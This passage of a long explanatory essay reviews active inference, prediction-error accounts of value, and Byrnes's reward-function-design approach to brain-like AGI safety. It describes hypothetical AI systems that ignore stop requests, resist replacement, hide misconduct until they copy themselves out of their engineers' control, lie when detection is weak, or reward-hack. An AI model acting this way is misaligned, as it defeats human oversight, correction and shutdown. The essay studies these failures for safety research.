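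Byrnes doubts that developers could collect the data. Most human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and a visible movement may be deliberate or a stumble. He also points out that the most interesting outcomes, such as a new invention, are absent from the record because they have never happened before. Beck's method therefore looks more promising for routine decisions than for research.

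### Why preferences and utilities are interchangeable

Millidge also thinks that Ratoff misunderstands the architecture. Ratoff treats predictive processing as an alternative to the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Millidge replies that predictive processing is an example of the thesis. The architecture makes an agent minimize errors, but someone still has to decide which two things are compared to compute them. If the agent's observations are compared with predictions learned from human behaviour, the agent imitates people. If the present state of the world is compared with a state that a designer has chosen, the agent pursues that state, whatever it is.

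A short formula shows why any goal will fit. Let $R(y)$ be the utility of an outcome $y$, a number that says how good the outcome is for the agent. A designer can turn it into a prior preference, and turn the preference back into a utility:

$$p_*(y) = \frac{e^{\beta R(y)}}{Z}, \qquad R(y) = \frac{\ln p_*(y) + \ln Z}{\beta}.$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how sharply the preference favours the best outcomes. Suppose coffee has a utility of 2, tea 1 and no drink 0. With $\beta = 1$, the prior preference is 67% coffee, 24% tea and 9% no drink. The agent "expects" coffee only in the sense that its designer gave coffee the highest utility.

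The conversion works just as well for a bad goal. If utility is the number of paperclips in the world, up to some maximum, each extra paperclip makes an outcome 2.7 times as probable under the preference. (Without a maximum the probabilities could not add up to 1, but a maximum of a trillion is enough to cause trouble.)

Putting this preference into the second form of expected free energy, goal fit plus information gain, gives

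$$\frac{-G(u)}{\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid u)}\big[R(y)\big] + \frac{1}{\beta}\, I(x;y\mid u) - \frac{\ln Z}{\beta}.$$

The last term is the same for every plan $u$, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent maximizes expected utility plus a bonus for information, which shrinks as the preference gets sharper. At $\beta = 100$, a nat of information is worth a hundredth of a unit of utility. Minimizing expected free energy therefore adds curiosity to a utility maximizer, but nothing in the formula requires the utility function to value people.

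Defenders of active inference largely agree about the mathematics. Beck says one can convert a reward function into statistics of actions and outcomes, and back, under fairly mild conditions. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Roman Leventov argues that active inference is the more general theory because it becomes a form of reinforcement learning when observations leave no ambiguity. This generality is useful to theorists, but it also means that an active inference agent can have any goal a reinforcement learner can.

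In another essay, *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, Leventov concedes that the most general form of the theory does not specify where prior preferences come from. He also equates active inference, as a general theory of agency, with instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Many safety researchers regard that tendency as a main source of danger, so the comparison offers little reassurance.

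### Worley's proposal and its set points

Gordon Worley wanted to use prediction error to explain what people value, to give AI developers a precise target. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, he described the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each somewhat like a thermostat. A control system sends a positive signal when its prediction error is small and a negative one when it is large. In his view, "good" and "bad" are names for how these signals feel as they travel up the hierarchy. Worley thought this explained why familiar things are pleasant and why people find unpredictable strangers creepy.

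The theory appeals partly because researchers could in principle measure prediction errors in the brain. The usual alternative, inferring values from behaviour, requires a lot of guesswork about what goes on inside the brain. Worley also found the theory simple and said it matched his experience of meditation, in which every sensation seemed to arrive with a positive, negative or neutral tone.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected that people often seek out surprises, and that engineers have found it useful to reward learning agents for reaching unpredictable states. He also warned against treating habits as strong evidence of a preference for predictability. Someone who eats the same five dishes may simply like them, and almost any competent agent seems to prefer predictability once it has learned how to get what it wants.

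Worley answered that the brain could contain a control system that predicts a certain amount of error and sends a signal when there is too little, which would feel like restlessness. Demski doubted that this could work, because that system would have to outweigh all the others, which act to avoid errors.

The main difficulty came up when they discussed sugar. Our ancestors wanted more sugar than they could usually get, so a brain that "predicted" plenty of it would have been wrong nearly all the time. Evolution kept the high setting because it helped people survive. Worley agreed that some predictions must be fixed or slow to change, partly to avoid the dark-room problem, and that "set point" was often a better term for them. He eventually said his idea looked more and more like ordinary control systems.

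But once the set points are fixed, they contain all the value. Suppose one person is content seeing friends twice a week and another once a month. The same mechanism can make both uncomfortable when their lives depart from their set points, but their values differ because their set points do. To give an AI either person's values, engineers would need a long list of set points and a way to trade them off. Prediction error minimization can't supply that list. According to another commenter, a model is a prediction if you adjust it to fit reality and an intention if you adjust reality to fit it.

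Fixing a prediction doesn't by itself turn it into a goal. Demski pointed out that a predictive system with some frozen parts might just have a few beliefs that evidence can't change. For the system to plan ways to make those beliefs true, some other part would have to treat their prediction errors as a penalty and learn to reduce it, which is reinforcement learning.

Another problem is that people care about the world as well as the state of their brains. One reader noted that an AI that tried to produce positive signals might conclude that everyone wants heroin. Worley thought that people's concerns about the world must show up somewhere in the brain, which seems reasonable, but the AI would still have to work out what those concerns refer to.

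Kulveit, who had developed a similar model of the mind, thought Worley's version left out the signals the body sends to the brain, which are presumably how needs such as hunger enter the system. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit draws a more cautious conclusion from his own model. He argues that if human minds work this way, several existing methods for learning people's values will have problems, and researchers should broaden their search.

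### Wen's agents that reason in words

Later proposals are more specific about how to build the machine. Bo Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, combines active inference with large language models. Designers normally write an active inference agent's model as tables of numbers. Wen, who works at IBM, replaces these with four sets of sentences:

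- The observation model (A) relates hidden states to observations, for example by stating what a symmetrical pattern should look like.
- The transition model (B) describes what actions do, such as the effect of rotating a pattern.
- The preferences (C) state what the agent should achieve.
- The initial beliefs (D) are assumptions with which it starts a task.

The language model is a fixed store of general knowledge, and its prompt is working memory. The agent also has a searchable record of past experiences, along with tools and code. After an observation, the agent reasons in words about how well its beliefs fit what it observed, using two equivalent formulas for variational free energy, and continues until both lines of reasoning agree. It ranks plans in the same way, using expected free energy. Many such agents form a hierarchy with human values at the top, in which error reports go up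 and preferences go down. An agent can carry out a plan itself, delegate it to an agent it has worked with, or recruit a new agent.

Wen expects several safety benefits. People could read the beliefs and preferences separately. A mistake by a low-level agent could not spread without approval from above, and several agents could check an important decision. Agents would also learn to drop a problem that was using too much time and computing power. Wen argues that the drive to minimize surprise makes agents cautious and responsive to correction.

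Only that last benefit is supposed to come directly from minimizing free energy. The others are mostly sensible engineering, and a developer could also give reinforcement learners readable goals, approval steps and spending limits. The argument about correction also fails without a suitable preference. Suppose an agent's preference distribution assigns 90% to finishing its task and 10% to an operator stopping it. If it can ignore a stop request and finish, doing so gives a goal-fit score of $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$, compared with $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$ for obeying. The agent will therefore ignore the request unless its designer adds a preference for obeying.

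Wen proposes to add constraints by hand, starting the system with "immutable safety constraints" in its prompts. But when errors stay high, his design lets a high-level agent create new agents with different preferences and beliefs. Something would have to stop that agent from dropping or reinterpreting the constraints, and the system might reduce its errors further without them.

Wen also expects the agents to develop strategies for gathering resources and preserving themselves, and recommends watching how obsolete agents facing replacement try to survive. As a safeguard, he requires the agents to state such aims in plain language as extensions of their core preferences. This only helps if what they write matches what they do. Wen fears that Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on written principles, may teach the model to produce safe-sounding answers, and the same could happen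 to his agents. Their use of the free energy formulas does not provide much assurance either, since a language model can discuss a formula without minimizing the quantity it describes.

No experiment has yet tested these safeguards. Wen calls the work conceptual and proposes to test it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, but solving them would show little about safety. He also suggests measuring how agents respond to correction during a task and how far they drift from their original constraints, which would be more useful.

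### Kiefer's deep alignment and Macrine's Driver

The philosopher Alex Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, doubts that an agent on an ordinary computer can value anything, even if it runs the equations of active inference. By deep alignment he means alignment of an agent's basic motivation, as opposed to its outward behaviour. He argues that living things are motivated by a tendency towards variety, which their bodies and habits constrain. In the mathematics, this is free energy in its physical form:

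$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[E(s)\big] - H[Q(s)],$$

where $E(s)$ is the energy of a state $s$ and $H$ is the entropy of the distribution $Q$ over states. If two states have the same energy, minimizing $F$ makes them equally likely. If one has an energy of 0 and the other of $\ln 4$, the result is 80% and 20%. The energies determine which state the system favours, and the entropy term keeps it from settling there completely.

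Kiefer thinks this matters only if the physical fluctuations of the hardware drive the agent's decisions. He calls such dependence a strong form of mortal computation, meaning software that is lost when its hardware fails. Digital computers suppress these fluctuations, so in his view a program that simulates an agent can have only the objective written in its code. That makes it prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way its designer did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its camera.

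Kiefer considers whether a homeostatic objective, one that keeps variables near a target, would solve the problem. A "paperclip stabilizer" might be less threatening than a paperclip maximizer, because it can have enough paperclips. Kiefer grants this but thinks the deeper problem remains, because the code still fixes the agent's objective, whereas living things can revise theirs, as people do when they change their habits. He suggests that an agent with no rigid compulsions would resemble the wise and reflective side of humanity, and compares this with Buddhist ideas of non-attachment.

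Kiefer wants agents in which no control structure is permanently beyond revision. This has an obvious drawback for safety, because such agents could revise a concern for people. LeCun wanted intrinsic costs that learning could not alter, so that an agent would not abandon them. Kiefer expects openness to lead towards wisdom, but that is a philosophical hope, and he offers no experiment to support it.

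Kiefer acknowledges that his principle secures little. By his account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. Agreement on particular values depends on constraints, including culture and learning history, and on agents operating at a comparable scale. So even if he is right about motivation, someone would still have to shape those constraints. He also advises great caution about creating complex synthetic life.

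Sheila Macrine's *Beyond the Engine* (2026) proposes an architecture in which an Engine models the world, a Driver generates goals, and an Interface connects the system to its surroundings through sensing and movement. This resembles the separation of drives and world model in the previous section, except that the Driver produces goals from the system's own need to remain viable. Macrine sees it as a weakness of language models that they have no stake in their own survival.

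She sets out three conditions for autonomous agency. The system's standards of success must arise within it, its viability must depend on its parts at every level, and it must be able to reorganize its own structure. She aims to build autonomous agents and does not present the architecture as a safety measure. Active inference supplies the modelling and the loop between perception and action, but the designer chooses survival as the source of the goals.

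That decision matters a great deal for safety. Hawkins was confident that a machine would fear being switched off only if somebody built in the fear, and this kind of Driver comes close to building it in. Replacing the Driver would also threaten what it exists to preserve.

### Whether explicit beliefs make goals easier to find

Minimizing free energy might make a dangerous agent easier to recognize, even if it doesn't make an agent safe. Wen hopes to do this by writing beliefs in ordinary language. Wilson, Constant and Albarracin (2026), in *Active Inference*, make explainability one of three criteria for agency, meaning that someone can trace an action's causes to the agent's internal states. The other two are that the agent acts on beliefs and desires, and that its actions follow coherently from its world model. They express all three in a standard mathematical model of decisions under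 uncertainty, so an inspector would at least know which quantities to look for.

Byrnes thinks the usual vocabulary of reinforcement learning is clearer than that of active inference. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he expects future programmers of brain-like AI to have a "reward function slot" in their source code, where they can put whatever they want. An inspector can read what is in the slot, but Byrnes finds it hard to picture what the source code of a capable active inference agent would contain.

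His example of a thermostat shows why the choice of vocabulary matters. Two thermostats, set to 18 and 22 degrees, control one heater, which runs only when both call for heat. An engineer can see at once that the heater will come on only below 18 degrees. Someone who says the thermostats "predict" 18 and 22 degrees has to do more work to reach the same answer. In the discussion under the post, Leventov agrees that active inference is an unhelpful way to describe a simple thermostat, but insists that the description is correct. He finds the theory more useful for comparing different kinds of AI, because "reward" has no obvious meaning for some of them, while he can describe any agent's goals as beliefs about the future.

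Byrnes's more serious objection is that wanting something is different from expecting it. A person may want to find a wad of cash in their wallet without expecting to, so they don't keep opening the wallet to check. He argues that a good design prevents wishful thinking by updating beliefs and plans in different ways. A prediction error shows what the right prediction would have been, but a bad result doesn't show which action would have been better. Leventov replies that perception exists to guide action, so researchers should also study the two together.

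An active inference agent's legibility depends mostly on how its designer writes the preference. If the preference sits in its own file, as in EcoNet, reading it is no harder than reading a reward function. In the temperature agent of Buckley and colleagues, however, the preference for 4 degrees can pull the agent's estimate of the temperature away from the true value. An inspector who read only the estimate could not tell how much of it came from evidence and how much from the preference.

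Access to the code matters more than the choice between the two theories. An inspector who sees only that someone carries an umbrella can't tell whether that person thinks rain is 10% likely and rates a soaking at 50 units of discomfort, or thinks rain is 50% likely and rates a soaking at 10. The expected discomfort is 5 units in both cases. Beck similarly complains that an observer who mispredicts a reinforcement learning agent may not know whether they were wrong about its beliefs or its rewards. For a simple program, an inspector can settle the question by reading the code if it stores beliefs and rewards separately.

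A designer can learn less from reading the file when the agent is a large trained network, because the network's learned aims may differ from the reward or preference written there. The designer also still has to work out what to write in the file, and Byrnes himself regards that problem as unsolved.

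## The case that the danger lies in the drives that are added

Byrnes has worked for years on what a designer should write in that file, and he thinks the lack of an answer is a main source of danger in future AI. He studies "brain-like AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that runs on the same kinds of algorithm as the human brain. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the preprint of a series he revised in January 2026, he warns that the wrong reward function would leave such a machine indifferent to human welfare, and he expects this to happen by default.

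### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes thinks a large part of the brain, the Learning Subsystem, learns from scratch. A neural network with random starting weights does this too, as does a memory that starts out empty. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum in the Learning Subsystem.

In the Steering Subsystem, the hypothalamus and brainstem follow rules that evolution wrote into the genome. Byrnes compares these rules to the part of a tax program that lists which form each state requires. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another responds to undernourishment by causing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, slowing growth and dulling pain. Some rules work without learning, which helps when learning by trial and error could be fatal. For example, mice apparently have a brainstem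 circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, such as a diving bird, and directly triggers running away.

The reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem differ between species. A squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex learn in similar ways, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the person's brainstem rewards social standing, among many other things. Byrnes gives a software example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games, received +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, and the same program would become extremely good at losing if a programmer swapped the two signs.

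In this account, the brain uses prediction error to build its world model but chooses actions by the reward it expects from them. If the reward were always zero, a game-playing program of this type would keep making random moves however long it trained. Byrnes also separates drives from explicit goals. The goal of getting out of debt, for example, comes from a person's innate drives and learned understanding of money.

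### Evidence from brains

The structures that Byrnes counts as learning from scratch are larger in animals with more flexible behavior. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of these structures, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

Cell types show a different pattern. Neuroscientists long expected the cortex to contain the greatest variety of neurons, and one estimated that it might have 1,000 types. In 2023, several teams published atlases that sorted the cells of the mouse brain by the genes they use. The greatest variety turned out to be in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, describe this with a power law,

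$$K \propto N^{a},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $K$ the number of cell types. The exponent $a$ is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, ten times as many neurons would come with only twice as many types. With an exponent of 1.2, they would come with 16 times as many.

Chen and Macosko's explanation is that a learning system can grow by adding copies of the same circuit, but every innate rule needs its own circuit. Even swallowing requires precise timing across dozens of muscles and information about breathing. This fits Byrnes's division well, but Chen and Macosko took the idea of the two subsystems from Byrnes and thank him for help with the writing, so their paper is not independent support for his theory. The atlases are independent, but they show only where the variety of cell types is, not what it does.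 A brainstem might need many cell types to control breathing and temperature, yet contain nothing like a drive for compassion.

Experiments that stimulate particular cells provide more direct evidence. In rodents, they have produced thirst, itching, nausea and an apparent experience of social isolation. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, shame and extreme generosity. In Asterisk magazine, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone also describes work from Catherine Dulac's Harvard laboratory on a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and increases social contact afterwards. These findings support Byrnes's claim that social motives depend on the same structures as hunger and pain.

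Other parts of the theory are disputed. Many evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, believe the cortex contains innate specialized structure. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network, which would mean the cortex starts with useful knowledge. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, and Byrnes thinks much of that argument is about how broadly to define the term. Marblestone finds the theory promising but says testing its details would take very large brain-mapping projects.

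An artificial network with random starting weights learns from scratch, so the dispute about the cortex matters less to an engineer than whether future AI will resemble the brain in the way Byrnes expects. Marblestone notes that if large language models can reach general intelligence without continual learning or a separate world model, this theory will be of little use to AI safety.

### Three classes of drive

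Byrnes divides possible drives into three classes. The first contains the drives a machine needs to become generally intelligent. His main candidate is curiosity, though he thinks curiosity alone might leave a machine looking for ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. The machine would probably also need a drive to pay attention to people, language or technology. Human newborns seem to have a drive to attend to faces and speech, and an engineer could build a rough version with existing speech recognition software.

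He expects that engineers could switch curiosity off later, because a capable machine that wants to invent a better solar cell will seek useful information anyway. But if he is right about the early stages, engineers can't train a brain-like core without any drives and add the first one afterward.

The second class contains all other human drives, from hunger and disgust to awe. It includes the social instincts that Byrnes thinks lie behind sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness. He argues that intelligence does not require these instincts, since high-functioning sociopaths can do science, make elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about ethics without caring about the answers. He relies partly on people he has known, and he grants that they have some social instincts. The argument still seems reasonable, because people with very different social instincts can be equally intelligent.

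The third class contains drives that engineers invent, such as a drive to predict share prices or increase a bank balance. It also includes a drive to do whatever a supervisor wants, though nobody knows how to write one. Byrnes thinks that some drives in this class could be very good for safety, but that researchers haven't found them yet.

He predicts that developers will combine the necessary drives with invented ones. Invented drives are easy to write and give good results early on, whereas human social instincts are hard to copy and unnecessary for an impressive demonstration. The prediction is based on developers' incentives, so developers who took the problem seriously could prove it wrong.

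### How the bank-balance drive fails

Byrnes's bank-balance agent starts out doing useful paid work, and it may find smaller loopholes before it thinks of hacking the bank. Suppose its daily reward is the change in its owner's balance. It might discover that a $50,000 loan raises the balance by that amount, although the owner is no richer. The engineers notice, subtract debts from the reward and retrain the agent.

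Reinforcement learning researchers constantly fix faulty reward functions. When they see an agent exploiting a flaw, they can change the scoring and start again, which is how they get good results. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game collected more points by circling through power-ups than by finishing the race.

The method works as long as the engineers can see the fault and the agent does not interfere with the repair. An agent with a good enough world model will predict that the engineers would stop it from hacking a bank. It can then get more reward by behaving well until it has copied itself to a computer they don't control. Byrnes thinks many simple drives could lead to secret plans like this. The agent doesn't need to dislike people or have a separate drive to survive, because being switched off would stop it from raising the balance.

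Adding a penalty for misconduct may not help. Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because a reward function can only penalize the lies it detects. Suppose an undetected lie earns 10 points and a detected one loses 50. If the engineers catch 30% of lies, a lie earns 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 50 = -8 points on average, so training discourages lying. If the agent becomes a better liar and they catch only 5%, the average is 0.95 × 10 - 0.05 × 50 = +7, and training encourages it.

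In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. He says that almost all reward functions in the literature are behaviorist, and argues that they will eventually produce agents that only pretend to cooperate. That conclusion depends on agents getting better at hiding misconduct faster than engineers get better at finding it. This seems likely for an agent much more capable than its supervisors, but is less clear for one of similar ability.

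### The connection problem

A designer might want to penalize harm itself, whether or not anyone detects it. To do that, the designer has to tell the program what harm is, and this is difficult for any drive written before the agent has learned about the world:

1. The designer writes the drive. At this point the world model is a network of random numbers and contains no concept of a person.
2. The agent learns. Some pattern of activity in the network comes to represent people, but it has no label, and a second training run would probably produce a different pattern.
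3. The drive still responds only to signals that its author could identify in advance, such as a voltage or a bank balance.
4. Unless something connects those signals to the learned pattern, the drive can't respond to a person the agent is merely thinking about, or to an injury that it predicts but has not yet seen.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this a symbol grounding problem. It arose in evolution too. The genome can't connect fear to the neurons in a mouse's visual cortex that will represent birds, because no particular neuron is certain to represent them.

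Brains partly get around the problem by processing many kinds of sensory input in two places. The visual cortex learns from scratch to interpret images, while the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, has an innate ability to detect a few patterns, such as faces and sudden movement. Taste signals also reach both the cortex and a separate center in the brainstem. Byrnes would give an AI two sensory systems as well, although some neuroscientists consider the duplication in brains clumsy.

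Innate senses can't recognize most of what people care about. Marblestone's example is feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. No innate circuit can recognize a scientist. Byrnes suggests that the brain handles such cases with Thought Assessors, circuits in the Learning Subsystem that learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. If a learned pattern helps predict an innate reaction, the assessor strengthens its connection to that pattern. The pattern can then trigger the reaction without the original sight or sound.

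A simple learning rule shows how this could work. Let $z$ be 1 when a person is thinking about a particular friend, and let $s$ be 1 when innate senses detect a human being. The assessor predicts $\hat{s} = wz$ and corrects the connection strength $w$ after each experience:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(s - \hat{s})\,z.$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.5, $w$ rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three meetings. When a letter from the friend arrives, the assessor outputs 0.875 even though nobody is in the room, so whoever reads the letter can feel sympathy for someone far away.

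However, if the assessor also learned from the letter, the empty room would count as proof of a mistake. Its response would fall to 0.44 after one letter and 0.22 after two, and the reader would gradually stop caring about absent friends. Byrnes therefore proposes that the detector stops learning when no person is present but keeps responding to thoughts of people. He develops the wider account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

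Some evidence supports parts of this mechanism. A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons signal whether each note it sings is closer to that memory or further from it. Those signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. Brains can therefore compute a reward from learned information and vary it with the social setting. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of their main learning center. This fits Byrnes's idea of many separate training signals, but nobody has identified an assessor for human shame or sympathy.

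Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can train the world model before adding any drives. They could then show it videos in which people have labelled every moment when someone gets hurt, train a detector to recognize the corresponding activity inside the network, and test the detector before any drive uses it. A core with pluggable drives suits this approach because its drives can be added later.

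Byrnes calls one difficulty with such labels the first-person problem. A video of Alice deceiving Bob may teach an agent to recognize deception by others, but the designer wants the agent to avoid deceiving people itself. Labelling the agent's own actions would solve that, except that the labels would again cover only the deceptions that people noticed.

### How a fixed drive can drift

Even a drive that is connected correctly may lose that connection as the world model learns. Suppose a cost term measures harm by reading the first of two numbers in the model's internal description of a plan. A very harmful plan starts out as (1, 0), so the cost is 1. Further training rotates the internal code by 60 degrees, and the same plan becomes (0.5, 0.87). The cost falls to 0.5, though the plan is just as harmful. After a rotation of 90 degrees, the cost is 0. If the rest of the network has adjusted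 to the new code, the model can predict as well as before, so tests of predictive accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Engineers can correct this kind of drift by retraining the cost term whenever the model changes. Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) are more concerned about changes in the concepts themselves in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. Someone who decides that cows count as pets will extend an old rule about protecting pets to cows. An agent told to produce diamonds may interpret that instruction differently once it learns about quarks. An agent whose goal is human happiness might start by helping people in ordinary ways and later conclude that forcing heroin on them would be more effective. Engineers can't settle such cases by retraining until somebody decides what the concept should now cover.

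Herd and colleagues call this representation drift. They contrast it with motivation drift, in which the agent's preferences themselves change, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. People are prone to motivation drift because anything that predicts a reward can itself become rewarding. This is how people come to value money, and how some end up collecting stamps even when their neighbors are hungry.

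Permanently fixing an agent's goals can prevent motivation drift, but it makes representation drift worse. People who lose their religious faith often continue to help the poor because they have come to value helping independently of the belief that first justified it. An agent with a single fixed goal has no other values to keep it stable when one of its concepts changes. Letting it come to value other things in their own right would make it more stable, but its preferences could then drift as people's do.

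Another benefit of fixed goals is that an agent that judges plans by its current goals has little reason to rewrite its own reward function, since it can predict that the rewrite would stop it from pursuing those goals. Herd and colleagues think this could work in principle but might be too slow, because the agent would have to predict the full consequences of every line of thought. The agent could also still fool itself by changing its representations. If it values rabbits, it could fill its senses with simulated ones.

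These are arguments from examples, and Herd and colleagues did not measure how often such changes happen. A machine whose world model never changed would have less of this problem, but it could not learn anything new. A fixed drive can also fail because the world changes. Chen and Macosko mention caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the caribou still migrate at the same time of year and miss the best food.

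### Copying human social drives

Byrnes explores two remedies. The one he finds more promising starts from the fact that human drives sometimes produce kind and honest people. In *13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of the same series, he proposes that researchers figure out how innate social reactions work so that engineers can build something similar.

Byrnes's recent work focuses mostly on two of these drives. Sympathy Reward makes other people's pleasure feel good and their suffering feel bad. Approval Reward makes being admired feel good. Even imagining being admired feels good, which he thinks is the origin of pride.

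Byrnes illustrates the difference from behaviorist rewards with a hypothetical bargain. If he presses a button, an all-powerful being will make a planet of happy aliens vanish and give his spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody will ever find out. He would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. An AI that loses reward only when someone catches it would not have that reason to refuse.

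Each drive also has risks. Sympathy alone might lead a powerful AI to keep everyone drugged and blissful. A drive for approval could restrain it by making it proud of respecting people's wishes, but might also tempt it to manipulate people into admiring it. The AI might also wrongly identify who deserves sympathy, and so spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears or ignore some people.

Byrnes is also unsure whether human decency depends on a chance of getting caught. If it does, a machine powerful enough to hide anything could lose its decency. He currently thinks some forms of pride would survive even extreme differences in power, but only if engineers set them up correctly. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he describes two ways of acquiring pride. A child may become proud of knowing about Disney princesses because she admires older children who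 know about them, or because she loves the films. He thinks the second route helps explain why some people care about finding the truth and sharing it, a trait that would be valuable in an AI.

Raising a machine in a loving family would not replace this work. People have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes suffering terrible injuries. A machine that keeps learning would also move beyond its upbringing and adapt to whatever its drives reward in the wider world. Byrnes also does not want an exact copy of human nature, which includes spite and a lust for power. He thinks engineers could probably leave some of these traits out, though with side effects nobody understands yet.

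### Supervising the machine's motives

The other remedy is to choose specific motives and train the machine to have them. Byrnes imagines engineers using labelled examples to train detectors for thoughts such as "I am being helpful" or "I am being honest". The machine would pursue a plan only if the plan scored well on these detectors.

Simply adding up the drives' scores would be risky. Suppose an honest plan scores 8 for honesty, 8 for keeping people in control and 7 for getting the task done, for a total of 23. A dishonest plan scores 0, 2 and 30, for a total of 32, so the sum favors the dishonest plan. If engineers required at least 5 for honesty and 5 for control, the machine would choose the honest plan.

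Detectors trained on familiar situations may fail in new ones. Byrnes suggests that the machine could reject any plan unlike the situations its detectors were trained on. If it were too cautious, it could not act, which is safe but useless. He expects that developers would then make it less cautious until it did something useful, with no guarantee that it would still be cautious enough. The machine could ask people for guidance instead, but to do this well it would have to understand which questions are fair and whether the person answering is confused.

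Byrnes thinks engineers might manage to give a machine a strong desire for "human flourishing", and that a flawed version of this could lead to anything from extinction to a very good future. He is mildly pessimistic about finding a version that deserves confidence in advance.

### What reward function design is missing

Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximize it. Similarly, neuroscientists interested in AI study how the brain learns from rewards far more than how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce them. He wants a field that studies the reward functions themselves.

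One of its main problems would be deciding how long rewards should keep shaping what an agent wants. If they never stop, the agent's desires come to match the reward function too closely, including its mistakes. An agent rewarded for human approval might then kidnap people's families to obtain it. If the shaping stops early, the agent will be guided by what it has learned so far, which may not suit situations it meets later. People sometimes benefit from incomplete shaping. For example, someone who avoids an addictive drug has learned to judge the drug bad, even though taking it would be highly rewarding. But an engineer who had written that person's reward function would see this as disobeying it.

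Byrnes has no general solution to this. The person-detector that learns only when people are present is a partial answer, since it limits learning in a particular situation instead of stopping it everywhere. He also suggests judging plans by how they unfold as well as by how they end. An agent could prefer plans in which people stay in control throughout, which would rule out disempowering them now and restoring their power later. He has described such preferences in words, but nobody has yet written a reward function that would reliably produce them in a powerful machine.

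### Why well-chosen drives might be enough

Human beings are the best reason for optimism. If Byrnes is right, the brain combines a general learner with innate drives, and many people with such brains keep promises when nobody is watching. Herd and colleagues similarly argue that most people are probably benevolent enough to greatly improve the lives of others if they had almost unlimited power. So a reward function that produces real concern for people may well be possible.

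Engineers also have tools that evolution lacked. They can inspect a world model before attaching a drive, combine several drives with minimum standards for each, and test the result in many simulated situations. They can leave out drives for revenge or dominance. A mistake in one detector need not be disastrous if others reject the same plan. If these methods worked, the predictive core could stay unchanged, and a good set of drives would make the machine safe.

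The evidence from people has limits, though. Nobody has seen how human drives behave in a mind that thinks much faster than a person and can copy itself. People with great power have often abused it, although Byrnes cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, as someone who seems to have stayed fairly level-headed.

A different approach is to choose drives that make rebellion unattractive even to a selfish machine. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed making AIs risk-averse. Suppose a machine's utility from $x$ dollars is $1 - e^{-x/100}$, so that it gains almost nothing from wealth beyond the first few hundred dollars. A guaranteed $500 is worth 0.993 to it. A rebellion with a 99% chance of unlimited wealth and a 1% chance of nothing is worth 0.99, so the machine accepts the payment, whereas one that valued every dollar equally would rebel.

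If the chance of success rises to 99.9%, rebellion is worth 0.999 and the risk-averse machine rebels too. Designers could respond by making it satisfied with less. If the formula uses $e^{-x/50}$, the payment is worth 0.99995 and the machine cooperates again. Byrnes objects that such bargains work only while people control what the machine can earn. Once it can act freely and support itself from a hundred sources of income, another $500 from its makers gives it no particular reason to do what they want.

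## Would a surprise minimizer withdraw from the world?

Critics of surprise minimization have usually worried that an agent would find a quiet place and stay there, whereas Byrnes worries about agents that pursue something in the world too effectively. The critics' objection, called the dark-room problem, was first raised against theories of the brain, so most replies to it are about animals. The replies still matter for artificial agents because each depends on something that gets the agent out of the room, and a designer would have to supply that in a machine.

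### The objection and its three parts

The philosopher Andrew Sims sets out the argument in *The Problems with Prediction*. If everything a creature did served to minimize surprise, its ideal home would be a place where nothing unexpected happens, and a place with no stimuli seems to fit best. But such a place has no food or mates, so a creature that moved there would die without offspring. Animals don't behave like this, so something other than surprise minimization must drive at least some of their actions.

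Sims finds three separate concerns in this argument:

- The negative problem is that minimizing surprise seems to mean minimizing stimulation of any kind.
- The positive problem is that surprise minimization seems unable to explain play, exploration and the seizing of opportunities, even if it gives a creature some reason to leave the room. Sims quotes Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket, since being rich would be an improbable state for that person.
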